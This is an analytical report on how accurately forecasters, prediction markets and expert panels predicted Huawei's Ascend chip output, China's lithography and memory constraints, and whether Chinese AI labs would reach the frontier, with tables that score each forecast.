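In October 2026 Chinese factories still depended on DUV machines, and EUV equipment was still in development, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Epoch expects that China won't succeed in building its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Whether this forecast proves right could depend on what counts as success. A laboratory could make one working chip in 2030 while mass production was still years away, so a fair test would be whether a Chinese factory is selling chips made with Chinese EUV machines.

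### Yield

Every wafer has defects, and a single defect can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is the yield. If defects fall at random, the usual formula is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Large dies suffer much more than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, the same rate of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The other two rows in the table use the same formula.

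| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Half of an Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% |
| Close to the largest possible | 800 mm² | 12% |

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these aren't its real figures, but they suggest why Huawei made its 2026 chip, the 950, smaller than the 910C. Both chips consist of two dies. At this defect rate, a wafer would produce 3.3 times as many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C. Each 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's peak speed, so the wafer would provide more than twice as much computing power.

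In December 2025, McGuire correctly forecast from Huawei's roadmap that the 950 would be less powerful than the 910C. The 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three quarters. He took this as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips at home, and Epoch agrees that poor yield was the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of export controls, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. However, the 950's smaller design lets Huawei make more chips, a benefit that a forecaster looking only at performance per chip would miss.

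### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip needs fast memory to keep its computing dies busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the computing dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

Another SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported by McGuire, Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips with two dies each, but the memory shortage would limit it to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips.

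SemiAnalysis correctly identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck, but its production figure was too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, roughly three times that figure. Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the restrictions took effect, and smugglers brought in more. An Ascend 910C uses eight such stacks, so if Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, as Epoch assumes, it had enough for about 1.3 million chips before assembly losses.

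By 2026 Huawei was running out, and had to design its chips around whatever memory it could get. Epoch's estimate of its production that year shows where the memory came from:

| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

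Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. That share is uncertain, and Epoch calls its figures for smuggling highly speculative, but rising prices also suggest a shortage. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reported that quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because of the cost of HBM. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000.

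Epoch forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of about 200-fold. By 2028, Epoch expects Chinese memory makers to have narrowed the memory gap to 11-fold, while Nvidia's better chips widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to ninefold. Nvidia's total advantage would then be about 100-fold, and Huawei's memory shortage would matter much less than it does now.

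People often reduce that forecast to the claim that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. It will be hard to score because it applies only if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM for memory. Other memory sources supplied 84% of Huawei's chips in 2026, and of those, only the stockpile must run out. If Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, its output could exceed 1% of Nvidia's even if Epoch was right about Chinese HBM.

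### Networking and software

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell chips in a rack so that any of them can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910C chips across 16 racks. It has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack and about 1.6 times the peak computing power.

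Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to join 8,192 chips. Epoch notes that Huawei can't give all of them full-speed connections to one another. The system has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per group and eight groups, and chips in different groups have to share links. It works well if the software places tasks that communicate often on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much speed the system loses over longer distances.

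McGuire forecast that even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected, it would have built fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would have made almost 300,000 comparable racks. His limit has held so far. In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems with 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000, or about two fifths of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

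Chinese reports differ on which systems Huawei was counting. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) put the number of 950 systems alone at over 1,000. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reported 1,000 Ascend systems of all kinds and said the 950 was only starting to sell on a large scale. The second version is more plausible because 1,000 of the 8,192-chip systems would need over eight million chips, more than five times Huawei's annual output, though smaller 950 systems would need fewer.

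### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he was answering lawmakers worried that China was gaining ground. He also warned them against a false sense of security. According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, he said that China was investing huge amounts and "catching up quickly".

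Other estimates from 2025 were mostly higher, and Epoch's later one is four times Kessler's limit.

| Source | Ascends made in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 |
| McGuire, main assumption, December 2025 | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high assumption, December 2025 | 800,000 |
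| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 |

These sources may have counted different things. Some 910Cs contain dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Kessler spoke of China's "production capacity", which might not include them. Some analysts may also have excluded the 910B, a smaller chip that Huawei sold. Epoch's figure is an estimate, since Huawei doesn't publish its output. Kessler was probably wrong about finished chips, but nobody outside Huawei and SMIC can check how many of them were wholly Chinese.

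His mistake was large, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion that Huawei produced far less computing power than Nvidia. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. About 80% were Blackwells, which have roughly 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the total was equivalent to almost ten million H100s. Huawei produced about 1.5% as much computing power if it made 200,000 910Cs, and about 6% if it made 800,000.

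McGuire did better by giving two scenarios for 2026. He assumed Huawei would make one million chips in the first and two million in the second, and Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between them. He expected Huawei to produce under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in the first scenario and about 4% in the second. Epoch now puts the figure at just under 4%.

In McGuire's second scenario, Huawei also falls further behind Nvidia as its output grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The combined computing power of those chips goes from about 5% of Nvidia's total to 4% and then 2%. McGuire concluded that even a hundredfold increase in chips by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's computing power.

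### Huawei's roadmap and what it shipped

In September 2025, Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips with dates and specifications. By December 2026, it had met the dates due by then.

| Product | Date in the 2025 plan | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | In mass production in the first quarter |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | DeepSeek was using it by 1 December |
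| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 8,192 chips | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Huawei had shown a 1,024-chip version in July and was selling 950 systems |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Huawei had moved one version forward to the first quarter of 2027 and the other to the third |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Still planned for 2028 |

Huawei also opened the 950 to customers who rent computing power. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave 30 September as the launch date in China and 30 November for the rest of the world.

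Huawei's 950 may have fallen short of its planned memory specifications even if it launched on schedule. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that both versions would use HBM made by Huawei itself. The 950PR's memory is probably not HBM, and it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Epoch also assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, while Huawei had planned 144.

Huawei also shrank its 960 system, at least in the version it announced in September 2026, from the 15,488 chips planned in 2025 to 4,096. Based on the total speed 杨 reported for the new system, each 960 chip, due in 2027, should be about as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

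McGuire predicted in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Epoch later calculated almost the same figure, 17.5. But Huawei has since moved up the release of its Ascend 960 chip and raised its performance target, and Epoch notes reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028. Both changes make a 17-fold gap in 2027 less likely.

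The plan gave no production volumes, and Huawei isn't making enough chips to meet demand. In October 2026 Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said the company was still far from meeting demand within China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to make more chips, faster. Another Huawei executive, Richard Yu, said China didn't have enough advanced manufacturing capacity for both phones and AI chips. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200.

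Xu also said that, by Huawei's own figures, the Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Nvidia could sell very little in China in 2026, so Huawei could lead there even with its share of the world's computing power falling and its production below 4% of Nvidia's total.

### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite images offer some check on these production figures. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour and turning fans suggested that three of the four were running.

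Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to estimate which chips would have filled the three buildings. Their estimate was about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

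The estimate isn't fully independent of the production figures, because the satellite images show the site's power but not its chips. The sales estimates are plausible, though, since the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by that spring. The estimate also shows that China is limited by chips rather than electricity, which Horinger has plenty of. Huawei has too few chips, and each does less computing per watt.

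The 7% figure compares two individual sites, not the total computing power of China and the United States. Only two of the Chinese data centres that Cottier and Bye examined closely were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

### DeepSeek on Ascend chips

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. In October, V4.1 Flash had come within about two points of Anthropic's best model on LiveBench. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, DeepSeek said the Ascend system was already handling large-scale user traffic, and that commercial use had now shown that Chinese chips could serve AI models to the highest standard.

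凤凰网 reported the measurements, taken on machines with the 950DT. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens, the model typically began to answer in 0.28 seconds and then produced 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek also stated that each chip could take in nearly 930,000 tokens a second, including text the system had already processed and stored, which made up 97% of the input. The rate for new text was 26,000 tokens a second.

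These results are good evidence that Ascends can serve a strong model to many people. They don't show how many Ascends DeepSeek has, or that it could train its next model on them. Epoch reports that DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Training depends more than serving does on fast connections between chips and on mature software, and Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

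An earlier Epoch AI article predicted that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers would still prefer Western chips for training when they could get them. DeepSeek's statement doesn't contradict that, because it is about serving users. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that the companies complement each other because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips. If DeepSeek trains a frontier model on Ascends before 2028, that would be evidence against Epoch's prediction, unless DeepSeek did so only because it couldn't get better chips.

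### Errors about what China could make and how much

In 2022 and 2023, forecasters mainly underestimated how advanced a chip SMIC could make with older machines. In 2025, they mainly underestimated how many chips China would make. Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's output were between a quarter and three eighths of Epoch's later count, though forecasts of the performance of Huawei's 950 chip were accurate.

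The difference arises largely because Huawei publishes the specifications of its chips a year or more in advance but keeps its production figures secret. Anyone who buys a chip can also take it apart to examine it. Huawei had good reason to hide its stocks of foreign dies and memory, so forecasters who worked from what Chinese factories could make missed many of the chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts.

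Supporters and opponents of the controls tended to err in opposite directions. Kessler, who was responsible for the controls, gave the lowest figure for Huawei's output. McGuire reports that the Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025 partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, but Huawei produced less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power the following year. Each error suited the policy of those who made it, since the controls look more effective the fewer chips Huawei makes.

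But the pattern rests on a few forecasts, and two of the forecasters don't fit it. SemiAnalysis said in 2023 that the controls were failing, then underestimated Huawei's output in 2025. McGuire supports the controls, but he tested his argument against a figure twice the highest public estimate, and that doubled figure turned out to be about right.

| Date | Forecast or claim | What happened | Verdict |
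|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls will keep SMIC at older processes, as many read the American aim | SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023 and has advanced little since | Wrong for 7 nanometres, not yet due for anything much finer |
| September 2023 | SemiAnalysis: the controls are failing | SMIC was still in the 5–7 nanometre class in 2026 | Cannot be scored, as it set no threshold |
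| April 2025 | Fouquet: China needs "many, many years" for EUV | Prototype reported, but no working chips | Cannot be scored |
| June 2025 | Kessler: at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Wrong |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis: 200,000–300,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Wrong |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis: memory is the bottleneck | Huawei used slower memory in half of its 2026 chips | Right |
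| September 2025 | Huawei: 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026 | In use by 1 December | Right |
| September 2025 | Huawei: 8,192-chip system in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,024-chip version shown in July | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | McGuire: the 950 will be weaker than the 910C | About two thirds of its peak speed | Right |
| December 2025 | McGuire: Huawei makes at most about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Just under 4% | Right |
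| December 2025 | McGuire: Nvidia's best chip is 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 | About seven times in 2026 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: no Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030 | Still in development | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | Shan and Patel: DeepSeek mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028 | Serving users on Ascends by December 2026 | Not yet due |

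## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasting sites record predictions as numbers, each with a deadline and a written rule for settling the answer. Crowds did well on the few yes-or-no questions about Chinese AI that have closed, and prediction-market traders stayed calmer than many commentators in January 2025. Forecasts of compute were much less accurate. Several of the rules also measured something different from what the question's title suggested.

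Metaculus asks volunteers for probabilities or dates and combines them into one community forecast. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of five cents means traders give the event about a 5% chance. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

### What Metaculus counted as "frontier"

In May 2023 dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026. Metaculus resolved the question as yes on 28 May 2024. The final forecast was 83%, which gives a Brier score (the squared error) of 0.029. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened the following January, in a Metaculus tournament supporting research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It resolved as yes after five weeks, and the forecast of 81% gives a score of 0.036.

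According to Metaculus, China had a frontier model by February 2024 but no frontier lab until late May, which is hard to reconcile. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model in February was still behind GPT-4, which was then 11 months old, so "frontier" can't have meant level with the best.

Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) set a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. It opened on the same day as the question about a frontier lab, and Metaculus settled both on the same day a year later. The same evidence probably decided both, in which case a lab needed only about that much compute to count as frontier. The crowd's median date for reaching the threshold was 3 July 2024, which was five weeks late, a small error given its range of February to November.

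A tenth of the leader's compute is a sensible threshold for a regulator deciding which labs to watch. But an official who saw only the question's title could have read the 83% as a forecast that China would catch up. If "frontier" had meant the most capable model in the world, the answer at the end of 2025 would have been no, and the same forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.69.

The definition also matters for a forecast that falls due this month. Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether a Chinese developer would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027. The forecast was 54% early on, as listed beside Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*, and later reached 71%. By September 2025 it was close enough to 85% that Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12*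 (2025) asked whether it would be above that level on 12 September. DeepSeek now serves users on Huawei's chips but gave up on training its R2 model with them. If the bar for a frontier model is low, a much weaker model from another company could still make the answer yes.

### The first model with 10^26 operations

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how much time would separate the first Western model to pass 10^26 operations of training compute, about five times GPT-4's, from the first Chinese one. When forecasting closed in January 2025, the combined forecast of 14 people had a median of 11.6 months, with its middle half between 6.6 and 16.1. They gave about a 1% chance that China would pass the threshold more than a year before the West.

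The question's time period began by 17 February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels "likely". OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with about 18 times GPT-4's compute, came out at around the same time, so the date doesn't depend on a single estimate. The question is about training rather than release, and xAI must have finished training Grok 3 somewhat earlier.

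No Chinese developer appears to have passed the threshold yet. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a figure it calls speculative. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about 10^25 in April 2026. Kimi K3 is the most plausible exception because of its size, but size alone isn't enough to work out its compute, which also depends on how much text Moonshot used and how many of its parameters the model uses for each word.

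If no Chinese model has passed it, the lag was over 21 months by early December 2026. The crowd's middle 50% range ended in June, but forecasters had given a 25% chance of a longer wait, so this would be an ordinary miss. Metaculus doesn't plan to resolve the question until January 2030.

A rough projection suggests how large the miss could become. If Alibaba's biggest training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the recent pace at the frontier, the company would reach 10^26 FLOP in about January 2027, 23 months after Grok 3. At the same pace, DeepSeek would get there in December 2027, 34 months after Grok 3. The chip shortage may well slow the growth of Chinese companies' training runs, but one of them may already have a large run under way.

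The lag in capability over the same period was far shorter:

| What the follower had to match | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Grok 3, February 2025 | None known by December 2026 | Over 21 months |
| GPT-4's compute | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, used about half as much | Over 37 months for DeepSeek |
| Grok 3's score on Epoch's index | Grok 3, February 2025 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None |
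| The best American score on Epoch's index | Various, 2025 and 2026 | Various | About six months |

The most striking case is xAI's Grok 3, the first model known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Four weeks before its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. The two models are about level in Epoch's December 2025 scores, with 138.7 points for Grok 3 and 139.3 for R1.

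The median forecast of an 11.6-month lag was too short for compute and nearly twice the actual lag in capability. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, an 11.6-month lag would make the largest Chinese training run about a quarter the size of the largest Western one, but Qwen3-Max used about 1/23 as much compute as Grok 3. The forecasters overestimated the size of Chinese training runs, and anyone who used their median to predict capability would also have underestimated what Chinese developers could do with small ones.

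The same mistake is clearer in a forecast for 2030. Metaculus asked how large the gap in training operations would be between the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries on 1 January of that year. In September 2025 the median was 2.8 × 10^25. Grok 3's training run had already exceeded Qwen3-Max's by 12 times that amount. For the median to be right, the absolute gap would have to shrink by more than 90%, even though most people expect training runs to grow. Only 24 people had answered, and most of them seem not to have updated their forecasts.

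Some traders on Manifold were even more optimistic, giving a 73% chance in May 2026 that the media would report a Chinese training run above 10^26 operations before 2027. The market's rules require a credible report rather than a measurement, so a company's announcement might be enough. If no such report appears by the end of 2026, the forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.53.

### When the rule decides the answer

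Test scores seem to be a clearer basis for settling forecasts than compute, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Metaculus also asked when a Chinese model, given a few worked examples, would beat GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The median forecast was 20 February 2025. DeepSeek reported 87.1% for the base version of V3 in December 2024. By DeepSeek's own figure, the forecast was about two months too late, or more if another Chinese company beat GPT-4's score first.

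But a score above 86.4% doesn't prove that a model is as good as GPT-4. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* pointed out that somebody had "technically" reached that score already, by training a small 13-billion-parameter model on contaminated data. Others asked whether stolen weights posted online would count as open source. Whoever writes such a rule has to settle these cases in advance or leave them to a judge.

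A stricter resolution rule can make a forecast depend on more than capability. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* required a Chinese model to score above 25.2% in 2025 and Epoch to verify the result independently. The market's probability was 23% that July. One trader thought a Chinese model would very likely be capable of the score, and that the main doubt was how its developer would deal with Epoch. Another doubted that Epoch would share its secret problems with Chinese companies at all. The 23% was therefore a forecast of mathematical ability multiplied by a forecast of cooperation between a Chinese company and an American tester, and nobody can work out either forecast from the 23% alone.

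Hardware thresholds can also be ambiguous. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese organization train a large model on GPUs* (2023) set the threshold at chips with more than 1,500 trillion operations a second, and its eight forecasters gave a median of 2 January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia advertised it at nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second using a shortcut that skips zeros, but the figure is about half that without the shortcut. V3 qualifies only under the higher figure, in which case the event had happened by December 2024, almost exactly when the median forecast expected.

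### Betting on the top-ranked model

Traders on Polymarket have bet for years on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. The markets use Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes, to decide the winner. Mousterou (2025) recorded the prices for the end of January 2025 on 3 January, before DeepSeek released R1. Google was at 83% and OpenAI at 13%. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed separately and fell under "other", which was at 2% in total.

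DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Ten days later, while newspapers were still covering the panic over it, traders gave DeepSeek a 5% chance of having the top model on 28 February, according to Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?*. They traded $703,000 on that question. The price fell to 0.2% by the day before the deadline, and xAI finished first. In two smaller markets, traders bet on whether DeepSeek would reach first place at any time by the end of March or by the end of June. It had not done so by either date.

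These traders had good reason to ignore the headlines. R1 was close to the top, but they were betting on first place, and the American companies were about to release new models. A 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 when the event doesn't happen.

In November 2025 Polymarket opened a broader market, *中國的人工智能模型會在6月30日之前成為第一名嗎?* (2025), on whether any Chinese model would reach first place by 30 June 2026. Traders gave this a 2.5% chance in mid-May and about 1% a month later, when Struct, a site that tracks trades, put the total traded at $438,000. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Chinese models are in the top five in 2026 but have not reached first place, so the traders appear to have been right again.

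A similar market runs until 31 December 2026. Its price was 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, and trades were at 6% to 8% by the middle of the month. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3, which ranked first on Arena for front-end coding. But the market uses the general text ranking, where K3 was only level with GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported.

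K3 also didn't lead people to bet on Chinese companies in a Kalshi market on LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of 2026. In late August, Anthropic's shares cost nearly 60 cents and nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). K3 was ninth in the ranking, and a version of it adapted by the American company Abacus.AI was fifth. Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI, so every contract would have paid nothing if that version had won. It also isn't obvious which country should get credit for such a win.

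By mid-October, traders on Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, 商傳媒 reported. That left about 3% for all other companies combined, including Chinese ones.

### What a leaderboard price can show

The choice of leaderboard also matters a lot. In October, traders gave OpenAI almost no chance of winning this contest for the most votes, yet a month later its newest model ranked second on two broad indexes. The December market also uses Arena's rankings without "style control", an adjustment for the long and neatly formatted answers that voters tend to like.

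The market price of a company's chance of ranking first doesn't show how far behind it is. Traders would give a Chinese company about a 1% chance of leading next month whether it was four months behind or forty. In January 2025, when R1 was one to four months behind on Epoch's index, DeepSeek's price was 5%. In May 2026, the best Chinese models were five to six months behind, and the price for all of them was 2.5%. Those markets had different deadlines and covered different companies, so the fall in price doesn't measure the increase in the lag.

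It is also hard to tell whether a very low price reflects a small chance or none. Someone who bought "no" at 94 cents in mid-June 2026 would make six cents by the end of December if no Chinese company took the lead. With savings accounts paying 4%, about two of those cents would only replace lost interest. Traders certain that an event won't happen therefore have little reason to push its price below two cents when the deadline is half a year away.

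Small markets can be badly wrong, because few people bother to correct them. Accrue lists $22.5 million of trades on the best model of February 2026. The market on whether a Chinese company would lead by December had drawn $25,000 by mid-June, about 1/900 as much. Another market was on which Chinese company would have the best model at the end of July. In mid-June, Polymarket traders had Alibaba at 66%, Zhipu at 22% and Moonshot at 4.9%, on total trades of about $6,200. The prices for all the companies added up to roughly 108% instead of 100%, which shows how loosely people had set them.

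A month later Moonshot announced K3. If K3 was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on 31 July, as seems very likely, the 4.9% forecast scores 0.90, the worst result of any crowd forecast here. The traders knew that Chinese companies were behind American ones but did not foresee which Chinese company was about to overtake the others. Most experts had similarly not foreseen DeepSeek's rise before V3.

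Ties matter because the top scores are so close. A tie for first place was enough for "yes" in the market for June 2026, but it isn't in the one for December. The monthly markets settle ties alphabetically by company name, so Alibaba would win a tie with Anthropic, while Moonshot would lose one to Google.

### How well calibrated the crowds were

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The crowds' scores on this record are less impressive than they look.

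| Forecast | Odds or median | Outcome | Score or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: frontier AI lab in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 | 0.029 |
| Metaculus: frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes, February 2024 | 0.036 |
| Metaculus: Chinese frontier model trained on American cloud computing before 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| Metaculus: Chinese lab uses a tenth of GPT-4's compute | July 2024 | May 2024 | Right |
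| Metaculus: Chinese model passes GPT-4 on MMLU | February 2025 | December 2024 or earlier | About two months late |
| Metaculus: Chinese lag in reaching 10^26 operations | 11.6 months | Over 21 months so far | Not yet due |
| Metaculus: compute difference in 2030 | 2.8 × 10^25 | About 12 times that in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Metaculus: Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027 | About 85% in September 2025 | Deadline is 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
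| Polymarket, January 2025: DeepSeek first on 28 February | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| Polymarket, May 2026: Chinese model first by 30 June | 2.5% | Apparently no | 0.001 |
| Polymarket, June 2026: Moonshot is the best Chinese company on 31 July | 4.9% | Very likely yes | 0.90 |
| Polymarket, June 2026: Chinese company first by 31 December | 6–8% | Deadline is 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

A final forecast can overstate the crowd's accuracy, because people know more by then. Metaculus publishes a "baseline" score that covers a question's whole life. At each moment it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a probability of 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 100. Metaculus averages this over the period the question was scheduled to be open, counting any time after an early resolution as 0.

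That explains why the crowd earned only 2.0 points on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*. An 81% forecast earns 70 points if it stands for the whole planned period, but people could forecast for only 35 of the planned 1,085 days. The published score implies that the crowd's average over those five weeks was about 77%. On the question about a frontier lab, where dschwarz and will_aldred's forecasters earned 25.5 points, the average was about 79%, so the final figures fairly summarize the crowd's forecasts on both questions.

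On the question about American cloud computing, the final forecast was well below the crowd's average over the year. Metaculus lists a final forecast of 15% and a score of 40.4 points over the full year, which implies that the average was about 34%. A forecast of 34% would have had a Brier score of 0.12 instead of 0.023.

Despite its good scores on the two "frontier" questions, the crowd may have been underconfident. If the chance of a frontier lab really was 83%, a crowd forecasting 83% should have expected an average score of 0.14, because it would have been badly wrong about one time in six. The actual score was 0.029 because the likelier outcome happened, and a more confident crowd would have scored better. The lab question resolved yes 19 months before its deadline and the model question almost three years before, so 81% looks low in hindsight.

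With so few questions, luck could explain all of this. Assuming the three settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are independent, the crowd gave a 57% chance to the combination of answers that occurred. A less confident forecaster who said 70%, 70% and 30% would have given it 34%, so the evidence favours the crowd by less than two to one. It takes about 28 independent questions to distinguish events with an 80% chance from events with a 65% chance.

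The questions also weren't independent. A serious setback for Chinese labs in 2023 could have made the answer to both "frontier" questions no, and the cloud question counted only if a Chinese firm trained a frontier model first. The three bets on DeepSeek in early 2025 overlap even more. DeepSeek didn't reach first place at any time up to the end of June, which means it also hadn't done so by the end of March or on 28 February, so counting these as three correct forecasts would count one event three times.

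## Expert panels and published prediction lists

Panel organizers choose their forecasters in advance, whereas anyone can join a forecasting site. People who publish yearly prediction lists usually grade their own predictions. Neither panels nor lists have produced many forecasts about capability gaps. The best-known one to come due was correct if first place in a ranking for front-end code counts as taking the lead, and wrong otherwise.

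### A Chinese lab on a major leaderboard

Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, publishes the *State of AI Report*, and each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), published on 9 October 2025, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard (e.g. LMArena/Artificial Analysis)". LMArena is now called Arena.

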